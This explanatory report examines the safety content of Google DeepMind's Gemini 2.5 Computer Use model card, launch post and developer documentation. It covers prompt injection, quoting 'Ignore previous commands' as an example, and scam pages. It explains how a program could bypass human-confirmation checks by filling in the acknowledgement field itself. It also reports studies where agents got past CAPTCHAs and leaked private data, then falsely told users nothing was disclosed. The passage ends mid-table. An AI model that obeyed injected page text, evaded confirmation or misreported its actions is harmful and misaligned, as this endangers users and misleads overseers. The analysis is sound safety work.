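# Safety content of the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card

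## The model and the documents published with it

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is an AI model that operates a web browser. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling on web pages. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 7 October 2025. In one demonstration from that day, the model collects the details of pets that live in California from a sign-up page, adds the pets as guests in a pet spa's customer database, and books a follow-up visit with a named specialist.

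Programs usually exchange data through an API, a fixed interface that one program offers to another. Some work still needs the screen, and Google DeepMind's launch post, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), gives filling in and submitting forms as an example. In computer use, the model does this work as a person would, taking a picture of the screen as input and returning mouse and keyboard actions. It can also use pages behind a login. Safety therefore involves more than preventing the bad text a chatbot might produce, because a browser agent (a model that acts step by step towards a goal) may already have paid for something or sent a message by the time anyone notices a mistake.

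Google has published a handful of short documents that describe how it handled this problem. The main one is a five-page model card, a developer's public summary of a model's purpose, limits, evaluations and safety measures.

### What Google released

According to the *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind built the model from the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model. The company then added post-training, meaning further training after the main run, to make the model better at controlling user interfaces. Google's release notes for the Gemini API date the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17 June 2025, less than four months before the computer use model. The two models share an architecture and training data, and the computer use model's knowledge ends in January 2025. Google also relied on the base model's safety evaluations.

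The extra training was mainly for browsers. Google DeepMind said the model showed promise on phones but was not yet optimised for them or for desktop operating systems. Developers can still use it outside a browser. The May 2026 version of Google's developer documentation, *Computer Use*, includes sample code for running an Android phone, in which the developer switches off browser-only actions and adds new ones for opening an app, pressing and holding, and returning to the home screen. Google used the same arrangement for its own phone tests at launch.

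Google offered the model to developers as a public preview through the Gemini API, either in Google AI Studio, its workbench for developers, or in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for businesses. Google warned developers that the preview capability might be prone to errors and security vulnerabilities, and advised against using it where nobody could correct a serious mistake.

Outside developers were not the first users, however. In the launch post Google DeepMind reported that teams at Google had already put the model into production, for instance to test user interfaces. "Versions of this model" had also been powering three other things:

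- Project Mariner, Google's experimental browser agent
- the Firebase Testing Agent, which tests apps for developers on Google's Firebase platform
- some of the agentic features of AI Mode in Google Search

Google's wording is looser than that of The Decoder's launch report, *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*, which stated that Google was using the model for all of them. A "version" could have had different training or safeguards, and Google DeepMind did not specify which version ran where. Readers therefore cannot safely assume that the card describes what AI Mode users encountered in October 2025.

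### How the loop works

To use the model, a developer writes a program that runs in a loop. One of Google's example requests is to search Google Shopping for highly rated smart fridges with a touchscreen, two doors and a price below $4,000, and list the three cheapest.

The developer's program sends this request to Google with a screenshot of the browser and, once the task is under way, a history of recent actions. The model returns a function call, a piece of structured text that names an action and its settings. Google's documentation lists thirteen ready-made actions, including clicking at a point, typing at a point, scrolling, dragging, going back a page and waiting five seconds. In the fridge example, the model returns the typing action with the search words and a position of 371 across and 470 down. Positions are measured on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid that covers the screen, whatever the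 screen's size.

The action may come with a safety decision from a Google service separate from the model. The service checks each proposed action before it is carried out and can require the user to confirm it first.

The developer's code then has to do the typing. In a window of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the size Google recommends, the code converts the model's answer into a point 534 pixels from the left edge and 423 from the top. It clicks there, clears the field, types the words and presses Enter. Google's samples do this with Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a program. The code then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model with the address of the current page, and the model proposes the next action. The loop runs until the model completes the task, an error occurs, or a safety response or the user stops it.

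Google's system only proposes actions. It can block an action or mark it as needing the user's confirmation, but the developer controls the browser, the accounts open in it, and the code that asks the user to confirm. Google's terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, but the model cannot check from a screenshot whether a given program complies.

The model can return several actions in one turn, and Google's sample code carries out all of them before it takes the next screenshot. If a pop-up appears after the first click, the model doesn't receive a screenshot of it until the last action is done.

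Prompt injection also reaches the model through the screenshot. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Google's documentation of September 2026 gives "Ignore previous commands" as an example of such a hidden instruction. The model needs to read the text on the page to do its task, and an attacker's text appears in the same image as the prices and buttons.

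### The launch documents

The card is the most formal of the documents. It describes the model, reports capability scores, lists intended uses and limitations, and then devotes most of its last two pages to "Ethics and Safety". This section names three categories of risk, describes the measures against them, and lists the kinds of testing Google did.

One of these is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave, as an attacker or a careless user might. Google DeepMind reported that specialist teams did this across its safety policies, but not how many attempts they made or how many succeeded.

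The card ends with a sentence on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's policy for testing its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk unless the developer adds safeguards. Google DeepMind placed the computer use model outside the framework's scope and did not assess it against these levels.

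The launch post announces the model to developers, with demonstrations, benchmark charts and remarks from early testers. Its safety section is a few paragraphs long, but the post includes material that the card lacks. It provides the name "per-step safety service" for the check on each action, and several examples of actions that developers can stop the model from completing on its own, such as getting past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep robots out) or controlling a medical device. In the post, Google DeepMind also urged developers to test their systems thoroughly before launch.

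Google DeepMind published an evaluation note, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), on the same day. It records the browser set-up and the standing instructions the model received in the capability tests, along with details such as which actions the testers switched off and how many people judged each attempt. Computer-use scores depend heavily on the set-up and instructions. The launch documents include no equivalent for the safety tests, which is a pity, because safety scores are likely to depend on the set-up in much the same way.

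The developer documentation is by far the longest of the four. It explains how to build the loop, how to handle a safety decision and what precautions to take, and it includes a long sample of safety instructions that a developer can give the model. Google kept rewriting it. The May 2026 version still centred on the 2.5 model, but by September Google had reorganised the page around newer models and labelled the older examples "Legacy". Evidence from the documentation therefore needs a date, because a 2026 version may differ from what developers could read at launch.

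The card refers readers to the technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series for further information. Google DeepMind describes that report as covering the generally available models in the series. The Computer Use model was in preview and so was not included, which means readers who follow the reference will find information about its base model.

Google was inconsistent in what it called the card. The card's title is "Model Card", and Google's index lists it with the other model cards. But Google DeepMind referred readers to the "Gemini 2.5 Computer Use System Card" in the launch post, and thanked people for their work on the "Model, API and System Card" in the acknowledgements of its evaluation note.

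A model card normally describes the model itself, including what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A system card covers the deployed system, including the filters, monitors and rules that the developer puts around the model. The difference is large for a browser agent because much of the protection sits outside the model. The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model card has elements of both. It describes a system that monitors the model's actions and mentions the contract terms that bind developers, which both belong in a system card, but it gives no measurements of how well these protections outside the model work. The name "model card" is less likely to mislead, because readers would expect a system card to include those results.

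### What happened to the card and the model

Google DeepMind noted in the card that it might update its model cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations as a model improves. It has done so for other models. *Model cards*, the company's index, gives January 2026 as the date of the card for Veo 3, a video model that developers had been using since July 2025. On 23 November 2026, the index still gave 7 October 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so as far as the index shows, Google had not revised that card.

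Google has since added computer use to general models. According to its release notes, the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gained the computer use tool on 29 January 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed on 24 June, with support for browsers, phones and desktops.

Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, wrote for Google DeepMind that computer use had previously been available only in the standalone 2.5 model. That overlooks the two Gemini 3 previews. Google shut down the Pro preview on 9 March, less than six weeks after it gained the tool, but the Flash preview had supported computer use for nearly five months when Quiros wrote. Google was nonetheless clearly moving computer use into its general models. In June 2026 Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the documentation for business customers, told developers to switch the tool on with Gemini 3 Flash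 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. An entry from after 17 November 2026 in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* lists computer use among the capabilities of Gemini 4 Neon. Google's index has no second card for a computer use model, so any model card reporting on the safety of computer use now has to come from the cards of general models.

Google has since shut down the preview model, probably on 28 July 2026. The date comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's developer pages. According to its entry for 1 October 2026, Google's documentation now gave that shutdown date, and Google advised users to move to Gemini 3.8 Flash or another Gemini 3 model with computer use built in.

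Google's other pages are only loosely consistent with this date. The release notes announce many shutdowns but not this one, and in September 2026 Google's documentation still listed the model as a "Legacy Preview", with sample code for calling it. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September, so Google must have written at least that part of the advice after the shutdown. The most likely explanation is that Google switched the model off in late July and updated its pages about two months later, though the July date rests on a single second-hand record.

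If the date is right, developers had the model for a little under ten months. The general Gemini 2.5 models stayed available longer. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted them to people who had actively used them before, but said it would keep serving them until further notice.

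## The risks the documents named

Google listed the risks of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in the model card, the launch post and the developer documentation. Each list has three entries, but the lists differ. The table groups the entries by the source of the risk and uses the developer documentation as it stood in May 2026.

| Where the trouble starts | Model card | Launch post | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
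| A hostile or unreliable web page | "Intentional adversarial misuse", with prompt injection as the example | Prompt injections and scams | Untrusted content and scams |
| A user with harmful aims | Same heading, no description | Intentional misuse by users | Policy violations, intentional or not |
| A mistake by the model | Unintentional failures in benign use | Unexpected model behaviour | Occasional unintended actions |
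| Harmful or private content in the output | Release of sensitive or harmful information | Not listed | Not listed separately |

The lists are most alike in how they describe mistakes. Google DeepMind in the card and Google in the documentation used the same sentence to say that the model may misread the user's goal or a web page and then click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. In the card, Google DeepMind added that the model could take an irreversible action that harms the user.

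Google Cloud's pages still included the documentation's list of risks in June 2026. By October, Google had cut the list in the best-practices section of its developer pages to one sentence, which covers untrusted content on screens and errors in carrying out actions but not deliberate misuse.

### Prompt injection as "misuse"

In the card, Google DeepMind classified prompt injection as "intentional adversarial misuse of the model". The phrase is defensible, since an attacker who hides instructions in a web page is misusing the model, but "misuse" normally suggests a customer asking for something harmful. In a prompt injection, the customer is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who may have no account with Google and reaches the model only through the page.

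The launch post lists misuse by users as one risk and prompt injections and scams as another. OpenAI had sorted the risks this way nine months earlier in its *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers its own browser agent. There, harm comes from a user who requests a harmful task, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents in long tasks, divides risks almost the same way, into user, environment and agent. The division is useful because each source of risk needs different safeguards. A model can refuse a harmful request, but refusals do little to protect a user whose harmless request leads to a malicious page.

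Google DeepMind's launch post referred readers to the card for a description of the model's three risks, including misuse by users. The card names misuse but doesn't describe it. Every detail after the word "misuse" concerns web content, specifically instructions embedded in websites and information whose reliability is hard to judge. The card doesn't discuss, for example, a user who has the model register thousands of fake accounts, though it later mentions actions that Google's policies prohibit.

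Information can also be unreliable without an adversary. A shop's page may show last month's price because nobody updated it. *AgentDoG* (2026), a taxonomy of agent risks from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with monitoring models built on it, lists indirect prompt injection and wrong or outdated information as separate sources of risk. The documentation's heading, "untrusted content", covers both, while the card's heading covers only indirect prompt injection.

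### Harmful content and harmful actions

The card's category for sensitive or harmful information covers hateful, biased, discriminatory, illegal or personal content that the model generates "or otherwise" outputs. The launch post's list omits this category, and the documentation covers it only to the extent that Google's policies also restrict what a model may write. The category is relevant to a browser agent, which can type an abusive message into a form, but it doesn't address actions that involve no such content, such as clicking "Confirm purchase".

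The documentation includes the same examples of harmful actions as the launch post, such as bypassing CAPTCHAs and controlling medical devices. In the model card, Google DeepMind referred only to "high-risk actions" that its policies prohibit, without giving any examples.

The missing examples matter partly because they involve harm to people other than the user. An agent that mishandles a medical device can injure a patient who never chose to use an agent. An agent that gets past a CAPTCHA does what the user asked but harms the website's owner, who wanted human visitors. This problem was foreseeable in October 2025. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark published four months earlier, computer-use agents usually tried to pass such checks to finish the user's task.

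The card's categories also mix causes of harm, such as "misuse" and "failure modes", with consequences, such as the release of personal information. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model paste a customer's address into an attacker's form. That incident belongs under both misuse and release of information, so anyone counting incidents by category would have to count it twice or choose one category. The Shanghai laboratory criticised earlier taxonomies for the same problem in *AgentDoG*, and proposed separately recording the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

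Google already had a cleaner scheme, which classified risks by outcome and treated their causes separately. In May 2025, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) named two key risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. Google's online questionnaire, *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, defines a rogue action as one that does not match the user's intent, whether the cause is a model error or a prompt injection. Google DeepMind did not adopt this scheme in the card.

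### Two cases

The documentation gives an example of one risk. A user asks the model to buy a Pixel, Google's phone, and the model comes across a scam that offers a free Pixel to anyone who completes a survey. Google warned that there is "some chance" the model will complete the survey.

In a scam, the scammer causes the harm, and the model allows it by treating a false offer as real. The page doesn't have to contain hidden instructions. It could be the same page that fools people, and an offer of a free phone even appears to help a user who wants to buy one. A filter that looks for commands addressed to AI models might therefore miss the scam.

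The harm falls on the user. Google did not specify what the survey asks for, but scams of this kind usually collect personal details or card numbers. If the model gave out a card number, the bank can cancel the card in minutes, but the user cannot make a disclosed home address or date of birth private again.

Google described the risk of a misread page only in outline. The model misunderstands a page and fills in the wrong form, which can cause "data exfiltration", a term that security specialists usually reserve for deliberate theft. In a task like the pet spa one in the launch demonstration, the model might mistake another company's enquiry form for the entry form of the spa's customer database and submit a customer's details to that company.

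In this version, the model made an error without being attacked, and a developer had let it submit forms unsupervised. The pet spa is the user and would be embarrassed, but the leaked details would belong to its customers, who had dealt only with the spa. When the card describes such failures, the only victim it mentions is "a user." If the model had put the details in the wrong field of the spa's own database, an employee could have corrected it. Once the form has gone to another company, the spa can ask for deletion but can't check whether anyone kept a copy.

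### How likely and how serious

Google published no figures for any of these risks. The closest it came to a probability was "some chance", and its lists include no severity scale or failures that testers had observed. The model card does mention "known safety limitations", which suggests that testers had seen at least some of these failures.

Such counts are possible, because OpenAI published one for Operator. Its testers ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled tasks they expected from users, such as purchases and email management. They found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were potentially severe or hard to undo:

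- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of email labels removed in bulk
- a reminder to take medication with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

A hundred prompts is a small sample, and OpenAI had to guess what users would ask for. Even so, a developer can plan around a rate of roughly one lasting mistake in twenty tasks, but not around a warning that mistakes "may" happen. OpenAI also sorted tasks and actions by severity, considering harm to people other than the user and how easily someone could reverse the result.

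The card gives "clicking the wrong button" as an example of an error but doesn't explain why it happens. *RiOSWorld* reports that agents frequently hit nearby pop-ups because their clicks were imprecise, so an agent could understand a page and still do the wrong thing on it.

The closest Google came to judging how severe the risks were was its warning to developers about the preview. In the May 2026 documentation, Google advised them to supervise important tasks closely and to avoid computer use for critical decisions, sensitive data, and tasks where errors cannot be corrected.

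This advice is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the card. The card lists access to health and financial records among the actions that need confirmation from a developer or user, which implies that the model may open them once somebody agrees. A developer building a tool for a clinic would conclude from the card that patient records were acceptable with a confirmation step, but from the documentation that they were off limits. The documentation is the safer guide, particularly for a preview product with no published error rate.

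### Risks missing from the lists

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already reviewed 124 papers and described sixteen threats, eight that arise within the agent and eight that come from attackers or malicious users. Google's lists cover the best known of these, including prompt injection, misreading of the screen and departures from the user's intent. The card also lists hallucination among the limitations the model shares with its base model.

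The documents leave a gap on timing problems. Chen and colleagues listed response latency (the delay before an agent acts) and scheduling errors (mistakes in the order or timing of actions). Both apply to Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, because a page can change while the model is generating its response or partway through a batch of actions based on one screenshot. Google advised developers that unexpected pop-ups and layout changes can confuse the model, but only as a tip about keeping the environment consistent.

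The survey also covers attacks on an agent's stored memory, which none of Google's lists includes. This omission is less serious because the model has no memory beyond its history of recent actions unless a developer adds one.

Google's lists of risks cover little of the harm that agents could do to people other than the user. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 test tasks for computer-use agents in twelve categories of harm. Fifty-seven of the tasks concern fraud and forgery, deceptive agreements, misinformation or harassment, whose victims are mostly people other than the user. Google's lists cover these harms only indirectly, through policy violations and harmful content. The lists also omit damage to reputations and disruption of public services, which are among the ten kinds of real-world harm in *AgentDoG*.

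Every instruction in the tests by Ding and colleagues looks harmless. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials. An agent that forwards it has understood the request and carried it out correctly, so this is hardly the misreading that Google described under unintended actions. The nearest match is the documentation's entry on policy violations, which includes unintentional ones. Most of the agents tested, none of them a Gemini model, took the harmful action at least once in three attempts on over 90% of tasks.

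Perhaps the most surprising omission is the misuse of logged-in accounts. In the launch post, Google DeepMind called the ability to operate behind logins crucial for general-purpose agents. An agent in a signed-in browser has the user's authority over everything that browser can reach, however small the task. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktop sessions for agents, calls this "ambient authority". Two months after the card came out, the security organisation OWASP (2025) included "identity and privilege abuse" in its ten main risks for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarised the entry as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access.

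Google's safeguards show that it was aware of the problem. The documentation's sample safety instructions require the model to ask before logging in to any account or managing saved passwords. They also forbid it to accept contracts on the user's behalf, though the lists of risks don't mention legal commitments either. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) later added a category for legal and compliance harm. A developer would therefore learn more about what could go wrong from Google's sample instructions than from its lists of risks.

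One account risk became known only after the model was no longer available. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents signed in as the user, read private information on one website, and then did a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose the information, and the task did not require them to. In 61.1% of sessions, the agents' choices on the second site still revealed it. In about a third of those sessions, the agent's final message told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. A filter on the agent's text would not catch this kind of leak, because an agent can reveal private information by picking one option over another, without typing any of it.

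## How user confirmation was meant to work

Google's main safeguard against wrong purchases and misdirected messages was to have the agent ask a person before acting. In the model card, Google DeepMind called the steps that required confirmation "high-stakes actions". A confirmation request could come from the model's training, a developer's instruction, or Google's per-step safety service.

### Where the request comes from

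The model card reports that Google DeepMind trained the model to recognise when a task involves a high-stakes action, such as making purchases, downloading files or sending messages on a user's behalf. It says the model also learned to ask the user for confirmation when a system instruction tells it to. A system instruction is standing text from the developer that governs the model's behaviour throughout a session. On a literal reading, the model would not have asked if the developer had written no such instruction. Google DeepMind may well have trained the model to ask unprompted too, but the card does not say so.

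Developers could choose whether to write the instruction. Google's May 2026 documentation included a long sample they could copy. With that sample, the model asks the user its question in ordinary text, as a "final response".

This conflicts with Google's other sample code, an example loop that treats any reply without an action as the end of the task, prints it after the words "Agent finished" and stops. If a developer had combined the two samples unchanged, the program would have asked whether to send an email, then quit without sending it before anyone could answer.

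The per-step safety service checked each proposed action, regardless of what the developer wrote. When it returned the safety decision "require_confirmation", the developer's program had to ask the user before carrying out the action. If the response contained no safety decision, the program could treat the action as allowed. The May 2026 documentation describes no way to switch the service off, so a developer who never thought about confirmations would still have received confirmation requests.

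Google did not explain how the service and a system instruction work together. If the user agrees to the model's text request to send an email, the service could still flag the click on "Send", and the user would then have to approve the same email twice.

### Which actions need a question

The card names four kinds of action that need confirmation. The sample instruction has nine headings, and most of the additions concern accounts, contracts and consent.

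| Action | Model card | Sample instruction, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Financial and retail payments | Purchases, transfers, regulated goods, gambling |
| Sensitive records | Accessing health or financial records | Accessing or changing health, financial or government records; revealing or changing identifiers such as card numbers |
| Communications | Sending them | Emails, messages, posts on social media and forums |
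| Files and data | Modifying or managing files | Accessing, downloading or saving files; sharing data; moving data between systems |
| Consent and contracts | Not listed | Terms of service, privacy policies, cookie banners, licences |
| Robot detection | Not listed | CAPTCHAs and any other test for human visitors |
| Browser data | Not listed | History, bookmarks, autofill data, saved passwords |
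| Accounts and identity | Not listed | Logging in, impersonation |
| Getting stuck | Not listed | Asking the user to take over |

Google DeepMind introduced the card's four kinds of action with "such as", so the safety service may have covered more. It clearly covered at least one other, since the documentation's example of a click that the service might flag is accepting a cookie banner, which is not on the card's list. Google published no full list of what the service flagged for the 2.5 model, so developers could only find out by running tasks and watching. The sample's longer list had no effect unless a developer pasted it in.

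Some listed actions are forbidden even if the user confirms them. Google's API terms forbid any use in clinical practice, so a doctor's confirmation would not permit the model to open a patient's file.

Under the sample instruction, the model should do all the preparation, such as filling in a form or writing a message, and ask the user to confirm just before the final irreversible step. If a user asks it to send money, the model opens the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and asks before it clicks "Send". This is a good design when the page isn't deceptive, because the user can review the finished form instead of answering a question at every field.

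Confirmation works less well on a dishonest page, because a web page can record text as someone types it, before anyone presses "Submit". In Google's example of a survey that promises a free phone, the scammer might already have the user's answers when the model asks for confirmation. The sample partly covers this by requiring permission before the model reveals a social security, bank account or card number. It doesn't mention home addresses or dates of birth, although a careful model might treat them as covered by the sample's rule about sharing data with third parties.

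The sample instructs the model to go ahead with anything not on the list. Google called this default "Actuate" and wrote that the model "MUST proactively perform all necessary steps" to advance the request. The list has to be complete, because the model would treat anything missing as permitted. It omits cancelling an appointment and changing the delivery address on an order.

### A CAPTCHA, step by step

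Google's documentation illustrates the exchange with a CAPTCHA. The model has tried to use Google, which has detected unusual traffic and requires proof that the visitor isn't a robot. The model describes the problem in text and proposes a click at a position 60 across and 100 down on its 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

The response includes a safety decision in the same list of settings as the click's coordinates. The decision is "require_confirmation", and it comes with a first-person explanation that the agent has encountered a CAPTCHA and needs the user to complete it. Google attributed the decision to "an internal safety system", but the explanation reads as if the agent wrote it, and a developer can't tell from the response which component did.

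The developer's program then handles the confirmation. Google's May 2026 sample prints "Safety service requires explicit confirmation!" in red, followed by the explanation. It asks whether to proceed and repeats the question until someone types yes or no. If the answer is yes, the program makes the click, takes a new screenshot, and sends it back with the page's address and a "safety_acknowledgement" field set to true.

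The example is inconsistent about what the user is agreeing to. The explanation is a request for the user to solve the CAPTCHA personally, but the sample code treats "yes" as permission for the program to click, so the software ticks a box that reads "I'm not a robot". Google's sample instruction has the same problem, since it forbids the model to solve CAPTCHAs and then requires it to ask the user for confirmation before solving one. Google Cloud's June 2026 documentation names bypassing CAPTCHAs as a policy violation but includes the same CAPTCHA example on the same page.

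The user was most likely meant to take over, solve the test and hand back control. A line near the end of the sample instruction supports this, as it tells the model to get the user's latest screen after a confirmation. But the sample code only waits for the user to type an answer.

The user also approves a description without seeing the action itself, because the sample doesn't print where the program will click. In Google's example, the model's text places the checkbox at horizontal coordinate 95, but the proposed click is at 60. In a window 1,440 pixels wide, those points are about 50 pixels apart, which is probably enough to miss a checkbox. A user reading the explanation couldn't notice the discrepancy.

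Google's sample code has a smaller problem with refusals. When the user types "no", it prints "Terminating agent loop" but then exits only the inner loop, which runs the actions from that turn. The main loop doesn't check for a refusal, so a developer would need to add that check. The model can also return several actions at once, so the program may already have carried out the first two when the user refuses the third.

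### Whether anyone answered

The program sends the acknowledgement to Google with the result of the action, after the action has been taken. If a program ignores a safety decision and buys something anyway, Google can object only once the program reports back.

Google rejects the next request if the program hasn't acknowledged the safety decision. In *ComputerUseToolset*, a bug report on GitHub, the developer anant-acog described using the 2.5 model with Google's own agent-building kit to collect information from the pipeline page of a drug company's website. The model proposed a click that the safety service flagged, and anant-acog clicked "Yes" in the dialog that appeared. The next request failed with an error stating that the program had to acknowledge the safety decision.

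In this case a person had confirmed, but Google's system rejected the request because the kit had apparently left out the acknowledgement field. The system checked for that field and had no access to the dialog, so a program that fills in the field without asking anyone should pass. The exchange does not identify a user or record when a question appeared on a screen, so Google cannot tell from it whether a person answered.

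The check catches developers who forgot that safety decisions exist, because their program stops working at the first flagged action. It does very little against developers who find the questions annoying, since one line of code can suppress them.

Google relied on a contract with those developers. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 23 March 2026, include a section on agentic services that names the Computer Use API. The section makes the developer "solely responsible" for what the agent does and ends with the sentence "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation."

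Google had added this section within the previous year. The 20 May version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) contains nothing about agents or confirmation. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists later versions from 25 September, 7 October and 17 October. Google DeepMind already mentioned the ban in its model card of 7 October, so Google probably added the clause either that day, when the model launched, or on 25 September.

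According to the model card, the terms prohibit developers from bypassing user confirmation where it is required. The March 2026 terms prohibit bypassing it "automatically", which is narrower because it does not cover a developer who clicks "yes" to every request by hand.

Google was also inconsistent about who must confirm an action. Google DeepMind's model card accepts confirmation "from a developer or user", Google's documentation requires the program to ask the end user, and the terms require only "human confirmation". Suppose a travel company has an employee approve every booking that an agent makes for its customers. That would satisfy the card and probably the terms, but not the documentation. The employee might notice that the agent clicked the wrong button, but wouldn't know whether the customer wanted the early flight.

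Google has some means of detecting violations because, under the March 2026 terms, it logs paying developers' prompts and responses for a limited period. A program that acknowledged hundreds of flagged actions, each within a second of the decision, would stand out because people need longer to read a question. But Google says it keeps these logs to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy, which is a separate document from the one containing the confirmation clause. Neither the terms nor the documentation mentions a check on how fast acknowledgements arrive.

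### The CAPTCHA on launch day

On the day of its release, the model briefly appeared to have ignored the rule about CAPTCHAs. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison tried a demo hosted by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. The agent went to Google's home page to run a search, was shown a CAPTCHA, and got past it. Willison published a post about this with a screenshot.

The report was wrong. Browserbase's service has its own CAPTCHA solver, and a longer video showed that this solver had solved the CAPTCHA. Willison (2025) retracted the post the same day, deleted several social media posts about it and wrote, "I deeply regret this error." According to the retraction, Gemini was "thinking about doing so itself" when Browserbase's software solved it.

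The corrected version is not evidence that confirmation failed or that it worked. Google's service checks the actions that the model proposes, but the host's software removed the CAPTCHA before the model could propose a click and receive a safety decision.

The demonstration exposes a limit that Google's documents don't discuss. Other software in the browser can act on the same page as the agent without any check from Google. A user watching the demonstration would have seen software solve a CAPTCHA without asking for confirmation, and would have had no way of knowing which program solved it. Willison, who knows the field well, at first credited the wrong one.

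### Confirmation settings in 2026

When Google moved computer use into its general models, it gave developers more control over confirmations. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/computer-use.txt* (2026), a copy of Google's documentation from 26 June, presents "configurable safety policies" as a new capability of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Google named seven policy categories in its October 2026 documentation. They cover:

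- payments, retail checkout and regulated goods
- changes to health, financial or government records
- emails, chat messages and drafts
- the creation of new accounts
- changes to files, data sharing and deletion
- cookie banners and privacy prompts
- terms of service and other binding contracts

These seven categories are the closest Google has come to publishing a list of what the service checks for, and they now include consent and contracts. The card called for confirmation before the model accesses health or financial records, but the new category covers only unauthorised changes to them. If the descriptions are exact, an agent could read a bank statement without asking the user to confirm. The categories also leave out CAPTCHAs and logins. However, Google wrote only that they "help to determine" when confirmation is needed, so other checks may exist.

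Developers can turn off some of the categories with a setting called "disabled_safety_policies". In Google's example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder by archiving old logs, and the developer disables the category for data modification. This is sensible because it spares the user from approving every file, but the same category covers data sharing and deletion, so those checks are turned off too. Google did not specify which categories developers can disable.

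A developer who disables a category gains more control over what the user is asked to confirm. The user, who owns the files, may not know that anyone made this choice. Disabling the category doesn't break the rule against bypassing confirmation requests, because the request may never arise.

According to Tech Dev Notes, Google renamed the setting from "safety_policy_overrides" on 25 June 2026 and added a warning that disabling a policy did not guarantee that confirmations would stop, and that programs still had to handle them. The new name describes the setting more accurately. By October the warning was no longer in the safety section, though Google still told developers there to prompt the user when a decision required it.

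The October sample code is worse than the May version, which waited for someone to type an answer. The October version prints the explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE", and the code below it then marks the action as acknowledged. Google evidently meant this as a placeholder, because it added the comment "Or TERMINATE" to the line and, in the text above the code, told developers to prompt the end user. But a developer who copied this function unchanged would automatically approve every flagged action, which Google's terms forbid.

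The example explanation for the user also got worse. The May example was two sentences about a CAPTCHA, while the October example is "Must check check-box", which could equally refer to a newsletter or a contract.

Other changes since the 2.5 model are improvements. The newer models attach a short statement of intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination", which a developer could show beside the confirmation question. Google also included sample code for a "yield_to_user" function, which the model uses to hand control back to the user and give a reason. In the example, the user has told the agent to ask if it needs a login code. This separate function lets a program distinguish a request for permission from a request for the user to act, which the 2025 CAPTCHA example confused.

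### What a confirmation can catch

A confirmation step can miss a dangerous action or interrupt a harmless one. Google DeepMind did not publish in the card how often either error occurs. OpenAI had already published confirmation rates for Operator, so the measurement was feasible. Microsoft gives no figures in the guidance for its computer-use agent, but it warns that the agent might not detect certain actions and might ask for a review when safety isn't a concern.

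Needless questions matter because people stop reading them. Under Google's sample instruction, the model must ask for permission both to accept a cookie banner and to move money, and cookie banners would come up far more often. A user comparing prices across ten shops could see ten questions about cookies before the one about the purchase. The drug company task that anant-acog described triggered a confirmation even though it was only a search for public information. The bug report doesn't specify what the click was for, but a cookie banner is a fair guess.

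Even an attentive user depends on what the program shows. Microsoft's system emails the request to designated reviewers, who may not be the people who started the task, and Microsoft tells them it is critical to confirm which activity the request concerns. In Google's May sample, the user sees the agent's explanation and, if the browser window is visible, the page. The explanation might be wrong, as were the final messages in some *AgentTell* sessions, which denied a leak that had happened.

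Some harmful actions would look fine to the user even when the agent asks for confirmation. In a task from Ding and colleagues, the user asks the agent to forward a document that contains credentials. The card's rules would require the agent to ask before sending it, but the user would probably agree unless the question mentioned what was in the document.

Operator's five serious mistakes in OpenAI's test give a rough idea of how much the card's list would catch. The email to the wrong recipient would have needed confirmation as a communication, and the food order with a wrong item would have needed it as a payment. The user would still have had to notice the error, which is easy if the confirmation request includes the address or the items and hard if it only asks whether to proceed. Under the card's list, the agent could have made the other three mistakes without asking. These were two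 bulk removals of email labels and a misdated medication reminder that might have affected somebody's health. None of the three involved a payment, a message, a sensitive record that the agent opened or, on an ordinary reading, a file.

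## Automatic safeguards and the duties left to developers

Google also described safeguards that work without asking the user. The model card describes a "safety monitoring and filtering system" that observes the model's actions, prevents high-risk ones that Google's policies prohibit, and blocks access to sites known for illegal or dangerous content. Content filters block harmful output. The per-step safety service in Google DeepMind's launch post and the "internal safety system" in Google's May 2026 documentation are probably this monitoring system, though Google did not confirm this.

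| Safeguard | What it checks | What it decides | What happens next | What Google did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
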